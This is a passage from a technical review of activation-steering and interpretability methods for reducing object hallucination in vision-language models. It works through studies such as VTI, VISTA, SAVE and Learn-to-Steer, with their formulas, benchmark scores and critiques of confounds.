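Li and colleagues next looked for the layers that determine the choice, using activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another and checks whether the answer changes. The method needs pairs of runs in which the model follows both instructions. The original models did this too rarely, so the researchers fine-tuned each one on 1,136 questions of a single type, mostly about an object's surroundings, which raised average paired accuracy to 52.7%. They then took two runs with the same picture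 and question but opposite instructions, and copied the attention output at the last token from one to the other. In all six models, replacing this output across a band of at most 12 neighbouring layers, in the middle to upper part of the network, was enough to switch the answer.

### One direction, learned in one model and used in another

Within that band, Li and colleagues looked for a one-dimensional subspace, meaning a single line through the space of hidden states, that controls the choice. They exchanged only the part of the hidden state that lies along a unit vector u between the two runs, and adjusted u until the exchange made each run produce the other's answer. Steering then sets that part to a fixed value:

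h' = h − (u · h)u + cu

Here h is the hidden state of the last token, u · h is its component along u, and c is the value chosen for that component. One value of c favours the image and another favours the prior. The formula sets the component along u to c for every input and leaves the rest of h unchanged, whereas h + αv shifts every input by the same amount.

The researchers then removed the fine-tuning and applied u to the original models, with no instruction in the prompt.

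| Model and method | Paired accuracy | Follows the image when it should | Follows the prior when it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with instructions | 14.7% | 45.7% | 68.9% |
| Original, steered along a random direction | 5.9% | – | – |
| Original, steered along u | 37.7% | 54.7% | 77.6% |
| Fine-tuned, with instructions | 52.7% | 62.5% | 88.4% |

Steering improved all six models, by 14.4 to 34.8 points. This is vector transfer, since u works in models other than the ones it came from, though the two versions differ only by light training. The most relevant result for hallucination is on following the image, where steering gained nine points, to just over half. Under a stricter rule requiring the exact wording of both answers, paired accuracy was 8.2% with instructions, 17.9% with steering and 35.9% after fine-tuning.

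The random direction scored below the unsteered models, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that it disrupts them. A simpler explanation is that both runs have the same prompt when there is no instruction, so a model steered in an irrelevant direction should prefer the same answer both times and score near zero. The control does show that editing an arbitrary direction is not enough.

Neither the fine-tuning nor the construction of u used any questions about colour, size, count or weight. Even a perfect score on the trained type would have raised the five-type average by only about 16 points, but steering raised it by 23, so at least part of the gain came from the other four types. The direction must therefore capture something broader than the training questions. But all five types share one format, in which a picture contradicts common knowledge and there are two candidate answers. A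 later section covers the separate tests needed to show whether a vector also helps with captions or other visual tasks.

Count and weight questions lagged behind the other types, even after fine-tuning. The original models scored 2.8% on count and 0.5% on weight, and fine-tuning barely changed the weight score, which is based on only 67 questions. When a sentence stated the fact, the same models scored 60.4% on count and 29.2% on weight. A model has to find and count the legs in a picture to report that there are five, and it has to interpret a balance scale to say that a pencil outweighs a basketball. It also had to answer without writing out any reasoning. A vector that gives the image more influence cannot supply a count or comparison that the model never made.

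### Components blamed for hallucination

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, used patching to search for the parts of a model that produce hallucinations. They ran five models on 1,000 questions from POPE's adversarial split. Each question had a normal run, a run with enough noise on the image tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, and further noisy runs in which they restored one component to its normal output. A component here is the attention step or the feed-forward step of one layer. Its indirect effect is

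IE = Δ(restored) − Δ(noisy)

where Δ is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one.

Liu and colleagues distinguish two groups of components. Those in the visual grounding pathway had a larger effect when the model correctly said no to an absent object, and those in the hallucination pathway had a larger effect when it wrongly said yes. The hallucination pathway had 6 to 30 components, depending on the model, mostly in the early layers and at the two ends of the network. Grounding components were mostly in the middle and later layers.

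When the model hallucinated, restoring a grounding component tended to push it towards the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues infer that the visual evidence was present but the language prior had redirected these components. The measurement does not establish this, because the normal run had ended in the wrong answer, so copying parts of it into the noisy run should lead towards that answer whatever the cause. A clear view of a park might even make "dog" more likely than noise does.

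The intervention was to multiply the output of the hallucination components by 0.25 or 0.5. In LLaVA, halving all 30 cost nine points of accuracy, so the researchers halved only the ten strongest. On 400 new questions, wrong "yes" answers fell by 40% to 76%, and accuracy dropped by at most two points. Assuming that these questions kept POPE's even split between "yes" and "no", recall follows from the other two figures:

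| Model | Wrong "yes" to absent objects | Accuracy | Recall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4% → 4.0% | 88.2% → 87.2% | 85% → 78% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 5.0% → 3.0% | 88.5% → 88.5% | 82% → 80% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 18.4% → 4.4% | 84.8% → 84.6% | 88% → 74% |
| InternVL3-8B | 15.6% → 5.6% | 88.4% → 86.4% | 92% → 78% |
| InternVL3-14B | 15.5% → 9.0% | 88.0% → 87.8% | 92% → 85% |

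Every model lost at least as many right "yes" answers as wrong ones. A general push towards "no" would have the same effect, as in the previous section's POPE example. Scaling down the same number of randomly chosen components did not reduce hallucination, so the choice of components matters. But the researchers had chosen components linked to wrong "yes" answers, and these may simply make "yes" more likely, whether it is right or wrong.

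Liu and colleagues also tested the unchanged intervention on AMBER. Wrong "yes" answers about relations fell by 36% to 47% in three of the five models. Wrong "yes" answers about attributes fell clearly in only two models, by 17% and 23%. Liu and colleagues suggest that invented objects and invented relations share a mechanism that attribute errors mostly do not. However, "no" was the right answer to every AMBER question they used, so an intervention that made the models more likely to say "no" to any question would also have reduced the errors. The weak effect on attributes is some evidence against this explanation, unless the models were more confident in their attribute errors.

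Inference-time intervention, an older method that shifts selected attention heads along single directions, lowered the rate of wrong "yes" answers by 4.1 points on average, compared with 7.4 for scaling down components. It did better than scaling only on InternVL3-8B, and only slightly. Within a typical hallucination component, the leading direction accounted for 45% to 69% of the variation linked to hallucination, depending on the model. A single static steering vector may therefore miss much of what changes when a model hallucinates.

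*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues, 2026) examines Gemma 3 4B in finer detail. It uses transcoders, networks that each imitate one feed-forward step with only a few active features at a time (64 out of 40,960 here), which makes it easier to trace a word back to particular image patches. In the paper's caption examples, blanking the ten patches that the trace ranked highest made the word less likely. Blanking patches had almost no effect when the question did not need the image, as with "What is 20 + 30?"

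They also traced 150 answers, 100 of them hallucinated, and trained a classifier on five properties of the traces. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a hallucinated answer above a correct one, was 0.68, against 0.55 for a random baseline. Hallucinated answers drew on slightly nearer tokens, on average 64 positions away compared with 70 for correct answers. This is consistent with a greater reliance on recent text, but it could also reflect the length of the answers. The study does not identify specific components as the cause, and it leaves interventions to future work. It covers only one model and one hallucination benchmark, so it provides no evidence about transfer.

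### Where the image information sits

Shukla and Kira (2026), in *SAGE*, measured how closely attention matches the object that the model is naming. For 500 COCO photographs, they compared the image region that each layer attended to with the box that annotators had drawn around the object:

IoU = area in both regions / area in either region

An IoU of 1 means that attention matches the object perfectly. Entropy is low when attention concentrates on a few image tokens. In the early layers, attention was spread out and matched the objects poorly. The middle layers had the highest IoU and the lowest entropy, and in the later layers attention moved away from the objects again. Attention shows where a layer reads from, but a layer may read the right region and still have little influence on the answer.

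The same study found that 88.4% of hallucinations came within five tokens after a punctuation mark or a word such as "and". Most words in a caption are close to one of these, so the figure means little without the equivalent for correct words. Position in the reply may also matter, because work on VISTA, a steering method covered in the next section, found that visual information fades as the model writes.

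Patching gives more direct evidence about where the model holds image information. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran a model on images of a yellow banana and a blue banana, then copied hidden states from the yellow run into the blue one. Copying only the last token's state changed the answer to "yellow" in 0% to 1% of cases, while copying every token's state did so in 60% to 84%, and the image tokens accounted for most of the effect. The answer can depend on a small part of the image. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025), blanking the 10% to 30% of image patches that received the most attention from certain heads made LLaVA-NeXT much more likely to answer from general knowledge, while blanking random patches had little effect.

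Li and colleagues could change the answer at the last token because their two runs used the same picture and differed only in the instruction. The image's content thus seems to be mostly in the image tokens, while whether the model follows it can change at the last token. A steering vector could act in either place. The best layer for steering is also hard to predict from where the evidence is easiest to read. In InternVL2, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' vector gained 3.4 points at layer 3 and only 0.3 at layer 26.

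### Detail that the encoder discards

Most of this evidence concerns plain attributes of clearly visible objects. Li and colleagues chose such attributes because image encoders tend to drop fine texture and small objects, and the redrawn pictures in their study did lose texture. Models probably fail to perceive small, distant objects more often than the figures of Veikherman and colleagues suggest.

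Many vision-language models use CLIP, an encoder trained to match whole images with captions. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports that this training favours overall meaning over fine detail, and takes features from three depths of the encoder to compensate. *un²CLIP* (2025) generates pictures from CLIP's output to show which features the encoder leaves out, then retrains it to capture more of them. Both methods change the language model's input, which steering its hidden states cannot do. *Vision-Centric Activation and Coordination for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) refines the visual tokens themselves, but still lists the encoder's ability to capture fine detail as a limit on its results.

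In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) found that when visual features carried less context from the rest of the image, the language model largely recovered the lost performance. It can do this because the image patches still contain the information needed to rebuild that context, but it cannot recover an object that no patch records.

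Before trying to steer a model, a developer can test for this failure by editing only the detail in question and comparing the hidden states. *See, Think, Use* (2026) describes a test in which researchers blurred the part of the image that a question asked about. A classifier on the encoder's output detected the blur, but the model's answer rarely changed, which suggests that the model failed to use what it had encoded. If the classifier had not detected the blur, the first thing to try would have been a sharper input image or a better encoder.

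## How a steering vector is made

A steering vector made from contrastive pairs contains every consistent difference between the two sides of the pairs, including any the researcher did not intend, so the choice of examples matters a great deal.

### The common procedure

Each pair has a positive example x⁺ and a negative example x⁻. For the park photograph, x⁺ could be the photograph with a true caption, and x⁻ the same photograph with a caption that adds a dog. The model processes both, and the researcher records the hidden state h at layer ℓ, usually at the last token . For pair i, the difference is

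Δᵢ = hℓ(xᵢ⁺) − hℓ(xᵢ⁻)

Researchers combine the differences from many pairs, most simply by averaging them:

v = (1/N) Σ Δᵢ

If the examples don't come in pairs, the researcher averages each side first and then subtracts:

v = (average of hℓ over positive examples) − (average of hℓ over negative examples)

The other common choice is the first principal component, the direction along which the differences are largest overall:

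v = the unit vector u that maximises Σ (u · Δᵢ)²

(Many programs subtract the average difference first, and so find the direction in which the differences vary most.)

Averaging the differences between paired captions and taking their first principal component can give different vectors. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, one for how well a caption fits the image and one for its length, and two pairs give the differences (1, 2) and (1, −2). The average is (1, 0), because the length differences cancel. The first principal component is (0, 1), which represents only length, because the length differences are larger than the fit differences. If the false caption is always the shorter one, both pairs give (1, 2), and neither method removes length from the vector.

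Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *SHARP*, use a plain version of this procedure to treat two causes of hallucination separately. They took two groups of questions from HaloQuest, a benchmark designed to provoke hallucinations. In one group, the image does not contain enough information for an answer, and they attribute errors there to the language prior. In the other, the question has a false premise, such as asking what breed the dog is in a park without one, and they attribute errors to the misleading context. A language model marked each answer right or wrong. For each group, they subtracted the average hidden state for wrong answers from the average for right ones, at layer 10, and then steered with a mixture:

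h' = h + α[βv_prior + (1 − β)v_context]

The strength α was 5, and β sets the balance between the two vectors. On POPE's adversarial split, each vector improved Qwen-VL on its own, and a β of about 0.4 worked best.

Simple classifiers could also distinguish the two kinds of hallucination from the hidden states. This is weak evidence that models represent the cause of an error, because the two groups contain different types of question and a classifier could succeed by recognising the question type. On LLaVA-1.5, SHARP lowered CHAIRs from 52.8% to 34.8%, but recall fell from 77.3% to 59.7% at the same average caption length, so the captions also left out many more real objects. Average POPE accuracy rose from 80.5% to 81.4%.

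The researcher must also choose where to add the vector. Some methods compute one for every layer and use them all. Others pick a single layer, often one where a classifier separates good examples from bad ones well. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *REVIS*, a later method, start from the top of the network and take the first layer that meets a condition:

L* = the largest ℓ for which average cos(h_right, vℓ) > average cos(h_wrong, vℓ)

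Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The hidden states h_right and h_wrong come from right and wrong answers to yes-or-no questions about 100 photographs. The condition holds if v points more towards h_right than h_wrong, by any margin.

Some researchers take vectors from text-only models instead of image data, and *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026) optimises a vector on one example instead of a large set of pairs. Later sections cover both approaches.

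### Masked images and false captions

*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering* (Liu, Ye and Zou, 2025) introduced visual and textual intervention (VTI), which adds one set of vectors to the image encoder and another to the language model.

The encoder vectors are meant to make image features more stable. When Liu and colleagues added noise to images, about 15% of the encoder's features changed substantially. Averaging the features over many noisy copies of an image reduced hallucination, whereas noise without averaging increased it. But averaging takes many runs per image and loses detail, so VTI estimates its typical effect in advance. The encoder processes 50 randomly masked copies of each example image, C₁ to C₅₀, and the difference is

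Δ = (1/50) Σ h(Cⱼ(image)) − h(image)

The first principal component of these differences across the example images gives a vector for each encoder layer and token position. VTI adds all these vectors when the model processes a new image. Liu and colleagues describe the perturbed images as mildly corrupted, but they report a mask ratio of 0.99. If that ratio is the share of each image hidden, the perturbed images are nearly blank.

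VTI computes the language model's vectors from pairs of true and false captions. GPT-3.5 listed objects likely to appear alongside those in each true caption, and LLaVA-1.5 wrote a false version that included some of them. VTI subtracts the last-token hidden state for the false caption from the one for the true caption, with the same image in both runs. It again takes the first principal component and adds the result at every layer. VTI computes both sets of vectors from 50 or 80 example images (the paper gives both numbers) and uses them unchanged on every benchmark.

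Liu and colleagues compared the principal component with a plain average on MMHal-Bench, using LLaVA-1.5. The share of hallucinated answers was 61.5% without steering, 58.0% with the average and 51.0% with the principal component. The benchmark has 96 questions, so the two versions of VTI differ by only six or seven answers.

For captioning, VTI applied both sets of vectors at a strength of 0.4. This lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRs from 51.0% to 35.8% and its CHAIRi from 15.2% to 11.1%. The encoder vectors alone lowered CHAIRs to 43.2%, and the language-model vectors alone lowered it to 41.0%. Recall rose slightly, from 75.2% to 76.8%, while captions became 8% shorter. For InstructBLIP, another early model, CHAIRs fell from 54.0% to 43.4%. In a separate test, doubling both strengths to 0.8 lowered CHAIRs to 21.8%, but Liu and colleagues chose 0.4 to keep captions at a similar length. Average POPE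 accuracy rose from 79.8% to 86.5% for LLaVA-1.5, from 76.3% to 81.8% for InstructBLIP and from 83.5% to 85.2% for Qwen-VL.

### With and without the image

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Life of Tokens*, studied how image information changes while a model writes. LLaVA-1.5 described 500 COCO photographs. For each description, GPT-4o listed the true words, the hallucinated words, and words for visible things it had left out. The researchers used the logit lens to rank these words against the rest of the vocabulary at each step. As a description went on, words for things in the image fell in the ranking and hallucinated words rose. Li and colleagues conclude that visual information fades as the language prior builds up.

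Part of this pattern has a simpler explanation. A model that has already written "bench" is less likely to write it again, and hallucinated words tend to come late in a description, so their rank should rise towards the end. Repetition does not affect words that the model never used. These ranked around 5,000th out of 32,000, which suggests that the model had some evidence for things it did not mention, though a word at that rank is far from being chosen.

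Their method, VISTA, adds visual information back at every step. It runs the prompt once with the image and once without, and subtracts the last token's hidden states at each layer:

vℓ = hℓ(instructions, image, question) − hℓ(instructions, question)

This is input-dependent steering, since VISTA makes new vectors for every image and averages nothing. It needs no labels or example captions. While the model writes, VISTA adds the vectors at every layer and rescales the result:

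h' = h + αvℓ

h'' = h' × |h| / |h'|

The bars denote a vector's length. After rescaling, the hidden state points more towards vℓ but is no longer than before.

VISTA also changes the output scores by adding the final logits, weighted at 70%, to the average logits from the five layers before the last, weighted at 30%. The results below include this step. In Li and colleagues' tests of the logit step, the lowest CHAIRs was 42.8%, so the vector probably accounts for most of the reduction on LLaVA-1.5.

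The strength was 0.17 for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, 0.12 for Shikra and 0.1 for MiniGPT-4. Li and colleagues chose these values on 100 separate COCO images. With greedy decoding, the scores changed as follows:

| Model | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Average POPE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46.4% → 20.4% | 12.1% → 6.9% | 84.8% → 86.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 35.2% → 19.8% | 10.7% → 6.0% | 76.8% → 77.1% |
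| Shikra | 56.8% → 31.4% | 14.8% → 9.7% | 81.3% → 82.4% |
| InstructBLIP | 38.0% → 27.4% | 10.7% → 8.1% | 84.4% → 84.9% |

The reductions in CHAIR are large, but Li and colleagues do not report recall or caption length with them, so part of the improvement could come from captions that mention fewer objects. The POPE results provide little evidence about the vector's effect. A one-word answer leaves no time for visual information to fade, so the researchers cut the vector's strength to 0.01 for that test, and the logit step may account for most of the gain.

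### The model's own captions

VTI needs someone to write false captions. Su, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering Decoding*, used hallucinations that the model had produced itself. The model described 1,000 COCO photographs, and a program divided the descriptions into sentences and checked the objects in each one against COCO's annotations. If a sentence named an absent object, every token in it counted as hallucinated. At each layer, the vector is

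v = (average h over tokens in clean sentences) − (average h over tokens in hallucinated sentences)

With only 100 photographs, the results were almost as good.

Before steering, Su and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish the two kinds of token in LLaVA-1.5 7B. The best classifier, in the middle layers, was right on 82.5% of held-out tokens. But the researchers sampled individual tokens, so tokens from the same sentence, which all had the same label, could end up in both the training and test sets. Some of the accuracy may come from recognising the sentence.

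Adding the vector directly gave mixed results. It improved accuracy on POPE's COCO questions by up to 1.8 points, but at a strength of 0.5 it lowered accuracy on the A-OKVQA and GQA questions by 3 to 3.5 points. Su and colleagues therefore run the model twice, steering once towards clean sentences and once towards hallucinated ones, and contrast the logits:

z = (1 + a) · z₊ − a · z₋

Here z₊ is the result of adding α₊v to the hidden states, z₋ is the result of subtracting α₋v, and a is the weight of the contrast. This is the contrastive decoding formula, with steering in place of the noisy image. The aim is to change the output strongly while changing the hidden states only slightly.

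In the toy model from the first section, with h = (2, 1), v = (−1, 1), α₊ = 0.2, α₋ = 0.4 and a = 1, the two runs give z₊ = (1.8, 1.2) and z₋ = (2.4, 0.6). The formula combines them into z = (1.2, 1.8), which lowers P("dog") from 0.73 to 0.35. Adding 0.8v in a single run gives the same logits. In any model whose logits depend linearly on the hidden state, the two-way method equals ordinary steering with strength (1 + a)α₊ + aα₋. Its advantage in a real model must therefore come from the non-linear layers after the edit. The second run adds 12% to 19% to the computing time if both runs are processed together.

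On LLaVA-1.5 captions, CHAIRs fell from 51.0% to 40.0% and CHAIRi from 14.7% to 11.3%. The reduction is smaller than VISTA's, but recall dropped only from 82.8% to 82.0%, so the captions lost few real objects.

The POPE gains look bigger. With greedy decoding, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 85.1% to 88.0% on COCO, from 79.0% to 85.1% on A-OKVQA and from 76.6% to 83.5% on GQA. The COCO figure is slightly optimistic, because 0.2 and 0.4 were the best of the strengths that Su and colleagues tried on those same questions. A more serious concern is the balance of answers. Assuming equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions, the published accuracy and F1 imply roughly these rates on GQA:

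| Model | Accuracy | Yes-rate (calculated) | Recall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 76.6% → 83.5% | 73% → 53% | nearly 100% → 87% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 75.2% → 83.8% | 27% → 41% | 52% → 75% |

Before steering, LLaVA-1.5 answered yes too often and Qwen-VL-Chat too rarely. Steering moved both towards answering yes half the time. A separate constant correction for each model could produce much of this gain, even if neither model used the image any better.

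### One feature from a sparse autoencoder

Because concepts overlap in a hidden state, an average difference may contain several of them. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for separating them. It is a network that learns to copy hidden states through a much wider middle layer, in which only a few units can be active at once. For a hidden state x, it computes

a = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc))

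x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest numbers. The matrices W and offsets b are learned. The list a, which is mostly zeros, records how active each feature is, and x̂ is the copy. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term penalises inaccurate copies, and the second penalises the use of many features, with λ setting the balance. Each feature j ends up with its own direction dⱼ, so the hidden state is approximately a sum of a few directions:

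x ≈ b_dec + Σ aⱼdⱼ

Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as "bicycle". The transcoders in the previous section are similar, but they imitate a feed-forward step, whereas an autoencoder reproduces the hidden state it receives.

*SAVE* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) used an autoencoder with about 32,000 features for LLaVA-1.6 7B. Training it took about 1.2 million image-caption pairs, and each layer needs its own autoencoder.

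To choose a feature, they asked the model 10,000 yes-or-no questions about objects, half of them about objects that were present. Each feature received a score:

sⱼ = (share of right answers with feature j active) − (share of wrong answers with feature j active)

A feature active for 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones would score 0.5. SAVE takes the feature with the highest score and adds its direction at one layer, x' = x + αdⱼ. It edits only the question's tokens. For LLaVA-1.6, the main results use layer 24, with a strength α of 15 for captions and 10 for POPE.

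This lowered CHAIRs from 31.2% to 21.4% and CHAIRi from 7.9% to 5.4%. Steering towards the feature most closely linked to wrong answers raised CHAIRs to 38.0%. As a control, steering with five random features gave an average between the two. However, steering with the three highest-scoring features together lowered CHAIRs only to 30.2%. If all three tracked visual understanding, combining them should not have removed most of the benefit.

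For LLaVA-NeXT 8B and Qwen2-VL 7B, SAVE instead sets the chosen feature to a fixed value and replaces the whole hidden state with the autoencoder's copy, which loses anything the autoencoder failed to reproduce. Compared with the original model, SAVE lowered CHAIRs from 34.2% to 28.0% for LLaVA-NeXT and from 40.0% to 20.2% for Qwen2-VL. Comparing SAVE with a copied but unsteered hidden state would show how much of the change comes from the feature.

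Average POPE accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 0.3 points across the three models. Park and colleagues report that steering LLaVA-NeXT corrected an average of 37 wrong "yes" answers and 41 wrong "no" answers per split, which is evidence that steering does not simply push the model towards one answer. But accuracy on that model rose by only about 0.1 points, or four questions in 3,000. If both results used the same settings, steering must also have made about 74 right answers wrong.

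Before SAVE, *Steering LVLMs via Sparse Autoencoder for Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) steered along sparse-autoencoder features. *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering* (2026) finds its features by comparing a clean image with a noisy one, and strengthens those specific to the image.

### What each contrast isolates

None of these contrasts isolates visual grounding, as the last column shows.

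| Method | Positive side | Negative side | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTI, image encoder | Average over masked copies | Clean image | Detail hidden by the masks |
| VTI, language model | True caption | False caption | Length, wording, amount of detail |
| VISTA | Prompt with image | Prompt without image | Image content, prompt length, whether the request makes sense |
| Activation Steering Decoding | Clean sentences | Hallucinated sentences | Position in the caption, subject |
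| SAVE | Right yes-or-no answers | Wrong yes-or-no answers | Difficulty, size of the object |
| SHARP | Right answers to trick questions | Wrong answers to trick questions | Difficulty, willingness to reject the question |

VISTA compares the same question with and without the image, so its vector cannot come from a difference in style between two captions. But "Describe this image" makes no sense without an image, and the model may be about to reply that it cannot see one. Part of the vector may therefore represent only the presence of something to describe.

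The image also brings its own associations, so the difference between the park photograph and no photograph could make a false "dog" more likely. In their work on REVIS, Wu and colleagues found that, in the deep layers, the average difference between activations with and without images overlapped strongly with a direction representing the language prior. At high strength, this vector made the model repeat itself endlessly or write nothing, which brought its CHAIR scores to zero. A later section covers their attempt to separate grounding from the prior.

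Averaging can also weaken the contrast. *Steer Where It Matters*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that the image affects only some of the tokens in a reply. In "A woman sits on a bench", for instance, "woman" and "bench" depend on the image far more than "on" does. Averaging the image/no-image difference over the whole reply therefore mixes a few informative tokens with many uninformative ones.

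Pairs of captions keep the image fixed and change the text, which comes closer to isolating truth, but the captions can differ in other ways too. In the example pair that Liu and colleagues print, the true caption has six sentences, while the false one has three, leaves out two benches and calls something "uncertain". If the other pairs are similar, VTI's text vector points towards long, detailed captions as well as true ones. A push towards length and detail cannot be its whole effect, since steering made captions slightly shorter.

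Using the model's own sentences for both hallucinated and clean examples removes differences between writers, but the examples still differ in their position in the caption. Su and colleagues found that hallucination increased as captions got longer, with a sharp rise at around 80 tokens. Hallucinated tokens therefore come later on average than clean ones, so the vector may partly capture the direction from late tokens to early ones. Comparing only tokens at similar positions would reduce this effect.

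The questions a model answers correctly tend to be easier than the ones it gets wrong. A model is more likely to be right about a large bicycle in the foreground than about a small dog behind a bench, so a vector or feature that separates right answers from wrong ones may represent how clear the object is. Strengthening it could make the model more confident without making the dog any clearer.

### Later tests of the early methods

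VTI and VISTA have since become baselines for newer methods, whose developers ran them again. The table gives the CHAIRs score from each set of experiments:

| Experiments by | Model | Unsteered | VTI | VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | 51.0% | 35.8% | – |
| Li and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | 46.4% | – | 20.4% |
| Wu and colleagues, for SHARP | LLaVA-1.5 | 52.8% | 36.8% | – |
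| Wu and colleagues, for SHARP | LLaVA-NeXT | 35.8% | 26.4% | – |
| Wu and colleagues, for REVIS | LLaVA-1.5 | 54% | 35% | – |
| Wu and colleagues, for REVIS | LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 30% | 29% | – |
| Wu and colleagues, for REVIS | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 31% | 35% | – |
| Park and colleagues | LLaVA-1.6 7B | 31.2% | 29.4% | 26.8% |
| Park and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 34.2% | 32.8% | 33.4% |

VTI's large reduction on LLaVA-1.5 appeared again in both later tests. In the SHARP experiments, however, captions were also 29% shorter and recall fell from 77.3% to 66.6%, neither of which happened in the original paper. On newer models, the improvement was usually much smaller, and on Qwen2.5-VL the score got worse. The Qwen2.5-VL result may be due to chance, since all the REVIS scores are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 captions and a standard error of nearly five points. Developers of a new method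 have less reason to tune an old one carefully, so these tests may understate how well VTI and VISTA work.

Neither the SHARP nor the REVIS experiments reproduced VTI's gain on POPE with LLaVA-1.5. Average accuracy fell by 0.7 points in both. The original gain of 6.7 points was measured against an unusually low baseline. Liu and colleagues report 79.8% for unsteered LLaVA-1.5 and name beam search as their default decoding method, while Li and colleagues report 85.5% for the same model with beam search. The 5.7-point difference between these baselines is nearly as large as the gain.

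Later methods have largely superseded the early scores. REVIS reduced CHAIRs to 30% on LLaVA-1.5 and 25% on Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 35% for VTI on both. *Steer Where It Matters* reports consistent improvements over earlier steering methods on five benchmarks, including POPE and CHAIR. It varies the steering strength from token to token, because a fixed strength also disturbs tokens that need no correction.

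## Choosing when, where and how strongly to steer

Static steering applies the same strength to every token, including words such as "on" that hardly depend on the image. There may therefore be no strength that removes an invented object, such as a dog, without also making some correct words wrong.

*Steer Where It Matters* measures how much each token depends on the image. The model writes a reply, then processes that same reply with and without the image. For token t, the difference is

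Δₜ = log p(token t | image, prompt, earlier tokens) − log p(token t | prompt, earlier tokens)

A Δ of 2.3 means the image made the token about ten times more probable. On AMBER's images, most tokens had a Δ near zero, and a small share of tokens accounted for much of the total. The study's cut-offs for selecting tokens suggest a less extreme pattern. For LLaVA-1.5, the least affected 5% of tokens had a Δ of up to 0.435 in either direction, which implies that the image changed the probability of nearly all the others by a factor of at least 1.5.

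Steering every token equally also changed the probability of many background words. Steering mainly at object words, identified from AMBER's labels, limited most of the change to those words. New images have no such labels, so a practical method needs another way to decide which tokens to steer.

### Retrieving a vector that suits the question

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, choose the vector by the meaning of the question. They took yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks, AMBER and SEED, and divided them into four clusters of similar meaning. The model processes each image and question with the right answer and again with a wrong one, and the experimenters record the output A of every attention head at the last token. The truthfulness vector for cluster i is the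 average difference over its questions:

Dᵢ = (1/|Cᵢ|) Σ (A_right − A_wrong)

They then reduce the noise in it with principal component analysis. When a new question arrives, a separate text encoder E converts it to a vector, and the program retrieves the Dᵢ of the cluster with the highest similarity:

cos(E(question), average of E over the questions in cluster i)

A second vector, the same for every input, is meant to strengthen visual perception. An object detector first lists what a photograph contains. The model then processes the clean photograph with a sentence naming those objects, and a noisy copy with a sentence naming absent ones. The difference between the resulting activations gives the vector. Since both the image and the sentence change, this contrast mixes perception with truthfulness. The method adds α times the first vector and β times the second, each only at the K attention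 heads where that vector is largest.

On LLaVA-1.5, CHAIRs fell from 51.0% to 30.8% and CHAIRi from 15.2% to 11.4%. The truthfulness vector alone lowered CHAIRs to 34.2%, and the perception vector alone to 42.4%. Yin and colleagues do not report recall or caption length with these scores. The scores are also questionable evidence for retrieval, which depends only on the text of the question. A captioning test normally uses the same request for every photograph, so the program retrieves the same vector every time and the method becomes static steering.

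MME is a better test because its questions on existence, number, position and colour differ in meaning. LLaVA-1.5's total rose from 565.3 to 660.0, but only the steered model used greedy decoding. The unsteered model scored 605.0 with greedy decoding, so the gain with the same decoding is 55 points rather than 95. The POPE results may have the same problem. Average accuracy on COCO photographs rose from 81.4% to 86.8%, but Su and colleagues measured 85.1% for the same unsteered model with greedy decoding.

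To isolate the effect of retrieval, Yin and colleagues combined all the truthfulness vectors into one fixed vector. The retrieved vectors did better on all four kinds of MME question, for both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL. On Qwen-VL's position questions, the fixed vector did worse than no steering. But they tried two to five clusters on MME itself, and four did best. They also searched 726 combinations of α, β and K, and they name no separate validation set. If the fixed vector kept settings chosen for the retrieved ones, the comparison was biased towards retrieval.

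In another of their experiments, vectors made only from POPE's questions about whether objects exist matched the originals on existence and number, but scored 10 points lower on position and 20 points lower on colour. This supports using varied questions, but does not show that a program must then choose between the resulting vectors. MAST, which a later section covers, also routes each input between clusters, but its clusters are groups of tasks.

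The same recipe had smaller effects on newer models, lowering CHAIRs from 47.4% to 43.2% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 28.4% to 26.4% on InternVL3.

### Predicting a new vector for each question

Retrieval can only choose among vectors that already exist. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer*, train a small network to produce a new one for each question. Their training examples come from POPE. For a question such as "Is there a dog in the image?", they make LLaVA-1.5 begin its reply with the right answer and finish the sentence freely, then do the same with the wrong answer. They average the hidden states over each reply at layer 14 and subtract:

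z = (average h over the right reply) − (average h over the wrong reply)

Steering with z itself requires knowing the answer, so it serves only as an upper limit. The network g has two layers with 100 units between them. It receives the hidden state of the last prompt token and learns to reproduce z, mainly by minimising

|z − g(h_prompt)|²

Training takes about a minute. At run time the method, called Learn-to-Steer, adds αg(h_prompt) at layer 14, with α = 1. The table gives POPE accuracy for LLaVA-1.5:

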